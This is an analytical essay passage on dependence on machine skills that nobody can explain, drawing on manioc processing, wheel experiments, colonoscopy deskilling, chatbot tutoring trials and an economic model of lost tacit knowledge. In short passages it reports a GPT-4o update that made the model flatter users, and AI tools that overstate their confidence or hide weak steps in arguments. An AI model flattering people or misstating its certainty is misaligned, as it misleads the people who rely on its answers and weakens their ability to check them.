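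### Food that is safe for reasons nobody knew

Joseph Henrich, who studies human evolution, argues in *The Secret of Our Success* that people mostly don't understand what they rely on and often do better as a result, whereas the comparison with debt suggests that they normally do understand it. The University of Notre Dame's *How should people approach traditions?* reprints his best-known example, manioc (also called cassava).

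Many kinds of manioc contain substances that release cyanide when people eat them. The Tukanoans of the Colombian Amazon scrape, grate and wash the roots to separate the liquid, the starch and the fibre. They boil the liquid into a drink, but leave the starch and fibre for two more days before baking them. The women spend about a quarter of their day on this work. Boiling alone would remove the bitterness and prevent immediate sickness, but enough poison would remain to cause paralysis, goitre and other illnesses in people who ate the roots for years.

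Henrich imagines a mother who decides that the steps for preparing a food are meant to remove its bitter taste. She experiments, finds a quicker way, and has more time for her children. Years later her family falls ill, and nobody connects the illness with the food. On his account, people who copied every step stayed healthier than people who reasoned about the steps, so evolution favoured a willingness to copy.

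Mercier and Morin, in *Blind imitation or a matter of taste?*, doubt that the Tukanoans copy blindly. They asked Darna Dufour, who did most of the research on this practice, whether the two days of waiting change the bread. She replied that fermentation gives it a sourdough taste and a better texture, and that people often comment on how well a woman's bread turns out. Waiting also takes no effort. *Reliance Upon a Toxic Staple Crop* attributes the choice of poisonous varieties partly to their higher yields. The Tukanoans therefore have reasons for what they do, although preventing slow poisoning isn't among them. Mercier and Morin admit that people may have begun by copying and come to like the taste later. They suggest offering bread made with and without the wait to people from other cultures to see which they prefer.

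If people process cassava for the taste, the practice is safe only as long as the better-tasting bread is also less poisonous. A reader of their post quotes the Swedish doctor Hans Rosling on an outbreak of paralysis in 1981, in a region where people had always processed cassava for three days. After a terrible harvest the government was paying record prices, so farmers sold all their processed cassava, came home hungry and ate the roots straight from the fields. Mercier answered that this was a different population and probably a case of acute poisoning, which people can more easily connect with food. Even so, people abandoned a custom that had protected them for generations when prices changed.

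Reasons also help people to see how widely a practice applies. O'Madagain and Tomasello (2022), in *Shared intentionality, reason-giving and the evolution of human culture*, give the example of someone who shows a novice how to gut a fish through a small hole in the neck. The novice can't tell from watching whether this works for all fish, all flatfish or only flounder, and showing her every case would take too long. They argue that human culture began to change much faster once people exchanged reasons for what they did. This claim about prehistory is difficult to test, but anyone who copies a machine's method has the same problem as the novice.

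### A wheel that improved without a theory

Maxime Derex and colleagues tested Henrich's idea in Lille in 2019, using a wheel that rolled down a one-metre track. The wheel had four spokes, each with a weight that people could set at any of 12 positions. Two things determined its speed. Weights close to the axle made the wheel easier to spin, and an off-centre weight, high up and toward the slope, gave it a push at the start.

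The researchers arranged 140 people, mostly students, in 28 chains of five. Each person had five attempts to make the wheel faster, and everyone after the first in a chain could see the previous person's last two settings and their speeds. Their pay depended on their own results and on those of the next person. Afterwards, participants looked at ten pairs of wheels and said which wheel in each pair would be faster, or that there was no difference. Guessing among the three answers would give about 3.3 right.

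In 14 of the chains, people passed on only their settings:

| | First person in the chain | Fifth person in the chain |
|---|---|---|
| Average speed on the last attempt (metres per hour) | 123.6 | 145.7 |
| Average score on the test of understanding (out of 10) | 4.60 | 4.47 |

The fastest possible wheel would have reached about 154 metres per hour, so the chains closed more than 70% of the gap without any improvement in understanding.

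In the other 14 chains, each person could also write down a theory for the next. The wheels improved at about the same rate. Of the 56 people who received a theory, 15 got one about how the weights affect spinning, 17 got one about balance, 6 got both ideas and 18 got something irrelevant. Those told about spinning mostly built compact, balanced wheels. They understood spinning better than people who had received no theory, but understood balance worse. Those told about balance understood balance better and spinning worse. Receiving an incomplete theory had narrowed people's search, and they didn't notice the factor it left out.

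The researchers found this narrowing in an unplanned analysis, and some of the groups were small, but it is still a useful warning for anyone who explains a machine's skill. If a program weighs hundreds of measurements and a doctor learns about the most important one, she may watch that one closely and stop noticing the others.

Other researchers disagree about what the wheel experiment shows. Högberg, Lombard and colleagues (2024), in *Human socio-technical evolution through the lens of an abstracted-wheel experiment*, got similar results from 90 people in Gothenburg. But they point out that a team in Lyon ran a version of the experiment and concluded that people's own technical reasoning matters a good deal. They think the experiment measures what people do but reveals little about their thinking. Someone may have a feel for the wheel that doesn't show up when she compares pictures.

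Saral, Ibáñez de Aldecoa and Derex, in *The roles of cultural transmission and causal reasoning*, avoided this difficulty by giving some people a task with no underlying rules to learn. They put 900 people into chains of five across two experiments. Some adjusted a digital wheel, and others moved four sliders that followed the wheel's hidden rules. A third group moved sliders whose rewards were fixed at random, so no theory could have helped. Rewards rose from one generation to the next in all three groups. People could always return to the better of the settings they had inherited, and *Trade-offs, control conditions, and alternative designs in the experimental study*, a review of such experiments, concludes that selectively copying successful solutions is enough for improvement.

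Understanding did help. People whose sliders followed the wheel's rules earned about 11 pence more per attempt than those with random rewards in the first experiment, and about 4 pence more in the second, which removed an accidental head start. The advantage came mostly early on. So a society can improve its methods without theories, though probably more slowly. Everyone in these experiments also saw the result of each attempt right away, whereas a family that shortened its manioc processing would have waited years to see the effect.

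### Knowledge held on trust

People have also always relied on knowledge that others can explain but they can't. The philosopher John Hardwig argued in 1985 that most of what anyone knows rests on trust in other people. He discussed a physics paper with 99 authors, some of whom could not have explained how the others arrived at the result. If knowing something required having all the evidence oneself, none of the 99 would have known what they reported.

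Hardwig's solution was that a person can have good reason to believe something without having the evidence for it, if she has good reason to believe that someone else has it. A patient trusts her doctor, the doctor trusts a journal, and the journal's editors trust the people who ran the trial. He thought this more rational than insisting on thinking for oneself, because a person who believed only what she could check would have very few, crude beliefs. On this view, a patient who can't explain how aspirin works is in no worse a position in 2026 than one in 1950.

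But the chain has to end with someone who has the evidence. For the explanation of aspirin, it ends with chemists, while for a move by AlphaGo Zero, it ends with people who know how often the program has won but cannot say why the move is good.

### A skill from last month

Tukanoan bread, aspirin and a good doctor's advice have all been tested in ways that don't depend on explanation. Over generations, people kept the bread-making methods that worked, drugs go through trials, and doctors can question one another. If a self-taught program worked out last month how to process bitter manioc in half the time, its method might not have passed any of these tests.

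The program also selects among methods, far faster than any society could, but it does so by whatever score its builders chose. If the score rewards bread that isn't bitter and takes little work, the program will drop the two days of waiting, just as Henrich's imaginary mother would drop the steps she thought unnecessary. The traditional method was tested by everything that happened to the people who used it, including illnesses that nobody traced to food. The builders could make the score penalize cyanide, but only because chemists have already identified it as the problem.

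Sifting practices by tradition has faults too. According to the University of Notre Dame lesson, it favours practices that help a community survive, which may not be the most truthful or efficient ones. It also takes lifetimes, while conditions can change quickly, as the outbreak of 1981 showed.

Trials are more promising for a new skill. A laboratory could measure the cyanide in the program's bread this week, but if nobody knew what to measure, researchers would have to follow families for years. Aspirin is the same molecule as in 1897, so every year of use adds to the evidence about it. But when a company retrains a program, some of the old evidence stops applying, and nobody can say exactly how much. London proposes that hospitals keep auditing a program after they adopt it, which seems the least they should do.

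The machine falls furthest short of a trusted expert when people need to question it. A doctor who doubts a colleague can ask what she considered and whether she would change her mind if the patient were older. A program may give no reasons, or reasons that leave out what influenced it, and a second program trained in the same way may repeat its mistakes. The people who tested the first program can answer questions only about the tests. They can say that the method worked in 300 villages, but not whether it will work in a wetter year, because they don't know whether rain matters.

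The month-old method may have passed a trial if results come quickly and people know what to measure. But it was selected only for what the score measures, and hardly anyone can question it. Once the trials are done, London's defence of unexplained treatments applies to the method, but Henrich's defence of tradition doesn't because the method has no history.

### How sure is the machine?

A good expert also says when she is unsure. In a February 2026 interview with *The Atlantic*, quoted in Conversable Economist's *Overconfident AI* (2026), Tao complained that AI tools "do not rate their own confidence accurately". They usually give no useful indication of confidence, or present every answer as certain. He did not object to tentative suggestions, which mathematicians make all the time, as long as whoever makes them flags the doubt.

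Accurate confidence labels would make a program's errors easier to find. Suppose a program gives a mathematician 100 answers, 20 of them wrong, and labels them all certain. She has to check all 100 to find the errors. If it instead labels 60 answers safe, with one error among them, and 40 doubtful, with the other 19, she can find 19 of the 20 errors by checking only the 40, which is less than half the work.

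OpenAI's *AI Is Ready for Primetime in Math and Theoretical Physics* (2026) reports Tao's worry that AI can produce polished arguments that hide the weak step. He was talking about the tools of early 2026, and later ones may be better at showing where an argument is weak. A machine-checked proof largely removes the need for such a signal, but most working mathematics is still ordinary prose. OpenAI warned that its manuscripts without Lean proofs might contain errors, but the warning didn't help anyone decide which to check first.

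Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, gives a philosopher's reading of the interview. He points out that a machine could report its confidence accurately and still be wrong about a particular answer. He is more interested in another remark, in which Tao compared getting a proof from an AI to arriving by helicopter, without the journey. Mathematicians who work toward a proof on foot, so to speak, go down many dead ends and learn which tools work and how different areas connect. Those who arrive by helicopter have the answer and little else. Schliesser calls this a trade-off between truth and "informativeness", by which he means roughly the insight that people used to gain on the way. (One of his readers suggested that a teleporter would be a better comparison, since people can at least watch which way a helicopter goes.)

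Mathematicians can avoid the trade-off by looking for insight after they have the answer, as Tao did with the Jacobian conjecture. Knowing the answer may even make the insight easier to find. But Tao chose to spend time on that, and a mathematician who is rewarded for new theorems might prefer to ask the machine another question. At the International Congress of Mathematicians in July 2026, Tao urged his colleagues to discuss the field's goals and values, according to the Simons Foundation's *Fields Medalist Terence Tao on Artificial Intelligence and Why We Do Math* (2026). A checked proof leaves little debt if the goal is to have true theorems, but most of the work may still be ahead if the goal is to understand mathematics.

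Schliesser expects checking to become harder and more expensive as machines solve the easier problems, because people will know less and less about the subject surrounding each new answer. He concludes that real experts will become more valuable. He may be right, but people have usually become experts by doing the kind of work the machines would take over.

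## Losing the ability to do without the machine

Dependence means being unable to perform, judge or teach a skill without the machine. Relying on a machine may also make the people who should be checking it less able to do so.

A delivery company that has used a route-planning app for ten years could depend on it in four ways. Its drivers may no longer be able to plan a route. Its managers may be unable to tell a good route from a bad one. There may be nobody at the depot who knows enough to train a new driver to work without the app. And the company may have to accept whatever price the app's maker sets, and any decision to change or withdraw the app. These problems often occur together, but one can occur without the others. For example, a manager who could no longer plan a route in a reasonable time might still recognise a bad one.

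### Performing the task

The best-known evidence that experts can lose a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some hospitals use a program that marks suspicious spots on the screen, but the doctor still moves the camera and decides what to remove.

*Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI program for colonoscopy at the end of 2021. From then on, the date determined whether the program was on, so doctors worked with it on some days and without it on others. The researchers compared about three months before its introduction with three months afterwards.

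| | Examinations | Share in which the doctor found an adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before the program arrived | 795 | 28.4% |
| Afterwards, with the program off | 648 | 22.4% |
| Afterwards, with the program on | 734 | 25.3% |

Without the program, the doctors' detection rate fell by 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). All 19 were experienced, averaging almost 28 years in practice. Budzyń and colleagues suspect that the doctors had come to rely on the program's marks and concentrated less without them.

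But this was an observational study, with no comparison group of doctors who continued to work without the program. Poland also suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, which gave the centres room for patients from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 examinations in the second period, compared with 795 in the first, and busier doctors may find less. The patients were also slightly younger and more of them were men, though the fall remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. The two centres with the highest starting rates had the largest falls, which would also happen if those rates came from three months that were unusually good by chance. Venet Osmani of Queen Mary University of London, quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), warned against concluding that AI alone was responsible.

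The results with the program on make the cause harder to identify. If the doctors had only lost the ability to work unaided, they should have done at least as well with the program as they originally did without it. Instead they found adenomas in 25.3% of these examinations, down from the original 28.4%, though the difference could be due to chance. A change in patients or workload would explain lower rates both with and without the program. Budzyń and colleagues suggest another possibility, that earlier trials exaggerated the benefit of these programs by comparing them with doctors whose unaided work had already worsened.

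A Norwegian trial came closer to switching the app off for good. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through about 5,000 examinations before they had a detection program, while they used it, and after it was taken away. The researchers counted the examinations in which the doctor found a growth (polyp) at least 5 millimetres across, whether or not it was an adenoma.

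| | Before | With the program | After its removal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven inexperienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| Six experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The program helped the inexperienced doctors find more polyps while it was on. After it was removed, neither group's detection rate differed clearly from its starting rate, once the researchers had adjusted for differences between patients. So there is no clear sign that the program taught the inexperienced doctors anything or weakened either group's skills.

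This doesn't rule out a loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall from 28.3% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors gained well over a year of practice between the first phase and the last, which could have hidden a loss. Three of them also did 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

Pedersen and colleagues think the studies' results may differ because the Polish doctors were still using the program on other days. Any loss might disappear some time after doctors stop using the program. In that case, the Polish doctors still had the skill but had got out of the habit of looking as hard.

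People who are still learning face a different risk, that of never acquiring the skill. *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) tested this on nearly a thousand students at a high school in Turkey. In each of four sessions, a teacher reviewed a mathematics topic, and the students practised and then took an exam on similar problems without books or computers.

The researchers randomly assigned classes to practise in one of three ways. One group had only their notes and textbook. A second group had a plain chatbot based on the language model GPT-4, which would give them the answer if they asked. A third group had a tutor based on the same model. The researchers had given the tutor the correct solutions and a list of common mistakes, and instructed it to give hints but not answers.

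| Help during practice | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without help (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| Notes and textbook | 28.4 | 32.1 |
| Plain chatbot | 42.1 | 26.7 |
| Tutor | 64.5 | 31.7 |

The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. It mostly did the task for the students, whose most common message was "What is the answer?" Its answers were right only about half the time, but the researchers found little sign that its mistakes caused the lower exam scores. They think scores fell mainly because students relied on it instead of doing the work themselves.

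The tutor, which was meant to teach, raised practice scores by 127% but made no clear difference to exam scores. It avoided the plain chatbot's harm to learning but taught no more than a textbook did. Students who used the plain chatbot didn't realize they had learned less, and those who used the tutor thought they had done better on the exam.

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, ran a similar test on 52 programmers, most with at least seven years' experience. The programmers had to learn Trio, a collection of ready-made code for running several operations at once. They had 35 minutes for two tasks, and a randomly chosen half could use a chatbot that could write the complete solution on request. All of them then took a quiz without AI.

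The programmers with the chatbot scored 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz (p = 0.01). Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% with the chatbot and 67% without. The chatbot group was not significantly faster, although everyone in it finished both tasks and 4 of the 26 people in the other group ran out of time.

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings to see how people had used the chatbot:

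| Use of the chatbot | People | Quiz score | Minutes on the tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| It wrote the code, then they asked questions to understand it | 2 | 86% | 24 |
| They asked for code and explanations together | 3 | 68% | 24 |
| They asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 |
| It wrote all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 |
| They asked questions at first, then left the coding to it | 4 | 35% | 22 |
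| It found and fixed their errors | 4 | 24% | 31 |

Some people had the chatbot do the task for them, while others learned from the same chatbot. But the groups were tiny, and people chose how to use it, so those who asked about concepts may have been better programmers or more interested in Trio. Even the people who asked only about concepts scored about the same as people with no chatbot.

Both experiments tested people within an hour or so of practice, so they can't show what happens over years. Evidence from ordinary classrooms is harder to interpret. Students often score much higher on homework they can do with AI than on supervised exams, but *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) points out that homework and exams also differ in format, timing and stakes.

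None of these programs was a self-taught system, and people already knew how to teach the skills. A student who has relied too much on a chatbot can still learn the skill from a textbook, but someone who has relied on AlphaGo Zero can't, because no textbook explains its moves.

### Judging the machine's work

A person who can no longer do a task may still be able to supervise a machine that does it. Rousse and Scapini (2026), in *The Fate of Expertise in the Age of AI*, call this "orchestration expertise", the ability to guide, assess and answer for work one may not be able to do oneself. They describe the eight-year-old daughter of one of them, who used a chatbot and a music program to make a song in an afternoon. A friend asked whether she had actually learned anything. Rousse and Scapini think she had, because she learned to tell when the lyrics did not express what she wanted.

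Their article is a philosophical argument with illustrative cases, so it doesn't measure how well people supervise. People can clearly judge some things they can't make. Most diners, for example, know when a soup is too salty. But a song or a soup is easy to judge because people can hear or taste the fault, while a program with a rare bug may run perfectly for months.

In the programming experiment, the two groups differed most on questions about debugging, which is finding out what is wrong with a piece of code. Anyone who supervises a machine that writes code needs this skill. People without the chatbot had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which plausibly explains the difference. Shen and Tamkin hadn't planned to compare types of question, so the result is only suggestive.

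In colonoscopy, doctor and program can catch each other's mistakes only while the doctor keeps looking for herself. Suppose that a program marks 80% of growths, and that a doctor working alone would notice 70%, including 70% of those the program misses. Together they miss

$$0.20 \times 0.30 = 0.06$$

or 6% of growths. If she stops looking anywhere the program hasn't marked, they miss 20%. The program works exactly as before, and nothing on the screen tells her that the number of missed growths has more than tripled. Budzyń and colleagues cite an experiment in which people's eyes moved less during colonoscopy when a program was helping. In another, on breast X-rays, doctors detected less when they expected a program's support.

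Michie and Hayes-Michie worried about jobs where such a failure could be catastrophic, such as air-traffic control and nuclear accident warning. That was why they wanted knowledge that people as well as computers can interpret, which they called the "principle of symmetry". They gave their warning in a single sentence, but the reasoning behind it is probably something like this:

1. A program that does such a job will sometimes meet a situation its builders did not foresee.
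2. People then have to notice the problem and take over, perhaps within minutes.
3. They can do this only if they understand what the program is doing and why.
4. So the program's rules must be in a form that people can read.

The third step is too strong for some jobs. An air-traffic controller who knows what a collision course looks like can spot one on her radar, which is separate from the program, without reading any of the program's rules. The argument is more convincing for an alarm at a nuclear plant, if the operator has no other way to tell whether the danger is real. She then needs to know which readings set off the alarm and why the program combines them as it does.

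Readable rules wouldn't be enough either. Chess experts had trouble understanding decision trees even though they could read every line. An operator who understands the rules but never runs the plant may also be too slow in an emergency, and needs practice to prevent that. Bastani and colleagues mention that the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots minimise their use of autopilot so that they can still fly safely when it fails.

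### Training successors

Today's controllers and pilots learned their jobs before machines did most of the work, but the next generation may not get that chance. Rousse and Scapini argue that supervision is also at risk, because people develop the judgement it requires by working in junior jobs, which AI may eliminate.

Ide (2025), in *Automation, AI, and the Intergenerational Transmission of Knowledge*, models how this could affect a whole economy. The model works as follows:

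1. Production needs an expert's knowledge and also some routine tasks, which either beginners or machines can do.
2. Beginners accept low pay for the routine tasks, because by working with experts they pick up tacit knowledge.
3. When a beginner becomes an expert, she is as good as the best expert she worked with or as good as her own best idea, whichever is better.
4. If machines become cheaper, experts use them for more of the routine tasks, and output per person rises at once.
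5. Fewer beginners then work with experts. The next generation of experts knows less and has less to pass on, so growth slows.

An expert who replaces a beginner with a machine saves money now, but much of the loss falls on the people she would have taught twenty years later. In Ide's model, the beginner has no savings, so she can't pay the expert to keep her on. Ide therefore concludes that firms automate more junior work than is good for society. In the worst case, so few beginners work with experts that tacit knowledge gradually disappears and growth stops.

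Ide then calculates how many percentage points the economy's yearly growth would lose:

$$\Delta g = 100\,(1+g)\left[1-\left(1-a\,x^{1/\theta}\right)^{\theta/T}\right]$$

Here *g* is yearly growth in output per person before the change, which Ide sets at 2%, *a* is the share of junior tasks that machines take over, and *x* is the share of growth that comes from passing on tacit knowledge, set at 65%. The number θ is a measure of how much experts differ in what they know, set at 0.5, and *T* is the 20 years that people spend first as beginners and then as experts.

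If machines take over 5% of junior tasks, annual growth falls by about 0.05 percentage points. If they take over 30%, it falls by about 0.35 points. Ide compares the first loss with a forecast that AI will raise productivity once by 0.71%, and the second with a forecast of 7%. Because the losses accumulate, they cancel the first gain within 15 years and the second within 20. By 2100, output is 2.7% lower than it would have been without AI in the first case and about 14% lower in the second.

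Ide says this calculation is neither a formal calibration nor a forecast. The result depends heavily on *x*, which the formula squares because θ is 0.5. If passing on tacit knowledge produced 30% of growth instead of 65%, the larger loss would fall from 0.35 points to about 0.07. The calculation also assumes that firms use AI only to replace beginners and that AI does not speed up innovation. If firms created new junior jobs after twenty years, growth would recover, but the knowledge lost in the meantime would still cancel the one-off gains.

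Some evidence supports the first part of the story. Ide cites 2025 research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that employment among early-career workers had fallen by about 13% in the occupations most exposed to AI, while employment among older workers in the same jobs had held steady or grown. The research measured employment, so it doesn't show how much knowledge firms failed to pass on. Some junior tasks teach very little, and Ide accepts that automating those would do no harm.

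The model also assumes that the experts' knowledge is worth passing on. If a self-taught system has found a much better method, some of that knowledge may be obsolete, and losing it would do little harm. Ide doubts, however, that existing tacit knowledge will become entirely irrelevant. People would still need some of it to notice when the new method fails.

Ide also considers programs that advise experts, unlike the machines in the main model, which do the junior work themselves. Such a program could help people who learned too little as beginners, but beginners who expect to have one later have less reason to learn now. Neither part of the model includes a machine that teaches beginners well enough to replace the experts they no longer meet.

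Daron Acemoglu, the economist whose 0.71% forecast Ide uses, published a related model with Kong and Ozdaglar in 2026, about knowledge that people produce for each other without meaning to. According to *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026), a critique of the model, it assumes that general knowledge builds up slowly and is most useful when combined with knowledge of local conditions. When someone makes an effort to learn, she gains information for her own use and adds a little to general knowledge. The model assumes that AI can replace the private information but adds nothing to general knowledge.

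Suppose that 100 farmers each try something new every year. Each farmer learns what works in her own field and adds one useful observation to what the district knows. If 5% of the district's observations go out of date each year, the total settles at 100 ÷ 0.05 = 2,000. If an AI system then recommends what each farmer should plant and 80 of them stop experimenting, their harvests may improve at first, but the total gradually shrinks toward 20 ÷ 0.05 = 400. In the full model, the loss of general knowledge also makes local trials less useful, so people do still less of their own learning. Acemoglu and his colleagues call the result "knowledge collapse". More accurate AI can even leave people worse off, because it gives them less reason to find things out for themselves.

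The critique makes five objections. The first two are that the division between general and local knowledge may not be fixed and that AI may be able to produce general knowledge. The third is that the collapse depends on how readily people stop learning when AI gives them answers, which nobody has measured. The last two are that people have often raised similar alarms and that the proposed remedy is politically unworkable.

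The objection about general knowledge is the most serious one for self-taught systems. AlphaGo Zero invented corner sequences that professionals now play, so a machine clearly added to what Go players know. The missing measurement also matters. The Turkish students seem to have made less effort when they could ask for answers, but we can't infer from this what farmers would do when their own income was at stake. The objection about politics is weaker, because a problem can be real even if nobody will vote for the solution.

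### Relying on whoever supplies the machine

Companies sometimes change or withdraw programs that people rely on. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, and reversed the update within days because it had made the model flatter people and agree with them too readily. In August it replaced GPT-4o, which was also the model behind the chatbot in Shen and Tamkin's experiment, with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, then restored the old model for paying customers after many of them complained. These cases show how much control a supplier has, but they are not evidence that anyone had lost a skill, since many of the complaints were about the new model's manner.

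An earlier example comes from Go, where DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition in 2017, after it beat Ke Jie, and never released the program. Players who wanted to study with an equally strong program had to rely on ones that other people built. KataGo users are safer because the program is free and they can keep a copy, so they can go on using an old version if they dislike a new one. But a copy is useful only on a machine that can run it, as Michie and Hayes-Michie found with Ken Thompson's tapes.

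Losing a skill also makes it harder for a customer to refuse a price increase. The delivery driver's app cut her nine-hour round to seven and a half. Suppose that after some years she has lost part of her skill and would need nine and a half hours without the app. The app now saves two hours a day instead of an hour and a half. Unless a rival sold a similar app, its maker could charge a third more and the employer would still be better off paying.

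### When losing a skill is worth it

Calculators, maps and many other tools have displaced skills, and hardly anyone wants to give up the tools. Few adults can work out a square root by hand, but people have gained far more from calculators than they have lost. Rousse and Scapini mention similar changes among architects, who moved from paper to computer drawings, and lawyers, who moved from libraries to databases. People have limited time to practise, and the time they save on one skill can go into another. If a tool hardly ever fails, a skill needed only when it does may not be worth keeping.

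The delivery driver's numbers support this reply. On days when the app works, she is an hour and a half faster than she was before she had it. On days when it doesn't, she is half an hour slower. If the app works on a share *s* of days, she breaks even when

$$1.5\,s = 0.5\,(1-s)$$

which gives *s* = 0.25. The app could fail three days out of four before she would have been better off without it. Her employer should probably buy the app and not worry much about the lost half hour.

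The same calculation is less reassuring for colonoscopy. Budzyń and colleagues cite a review of 20 randomised trials in which detection programs raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If both that gain and the 6-point loss on unaided days are real, a hospital's overall detection rate rises once it uses the program for more than about 43% of examinations. The Polish centres used it for 53%, yet their overall rate, counting examinations with and without the program, fell from 28.4% to about 24% in the second period. Either something else lowered detection, or the program helped much less than it did in the trials.

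Calculators also cause only one of the four kinds of dependence. People who use them may be unable to do long division, but they can still notice that a £4,000 restaurant bill for two must be wrong. Schools still teach arithmetic, so plenty of people can pass it on, and anyone can buy a calculator from another maker. A self-taught system whose method nobody can explain could leave people dependent in all four ways. The many false alarms about new tools are a good reason to be sceptical of the next alarm, but most of those tools did things that somebody could still explain and check.

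Teaching could be the best answer to dependence. A driver who has learned the app's method can plan a round when the app fails and show a colleague how to do it, and her employer can refuse to pay more for the app. In the network game, some groups of players kept using a machine's strategy for generations after the machines had gone. But someone who has learned a method without the reasons for it may still need the machine when conditions change.

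There is also some evidence that chatbots can teach. *ChatGPT-generated help produces learning gains equivalent to human tutor-authored help* describes an experiment with 274 people. Those who received hints written by ChatGPT on mathematics problems had learning gains of 17%, compared with 1.85% for people who received no help. The Turkish students without a chatbot, however, had their notes and textbook, and the tutor had no measurable benefit over those. The owner of a tutoring program therefore has to test what people can do without it to find out whether it teaches them.

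An employer who can't teach the method could have people work without the machine from time to time, as the aviation authority recommends for pilots. That may help, but the Polish doctors worked without the program in almost half of their examinations. If the program caused their detection rate to fall, that much practice wasn't enough to prevent it.
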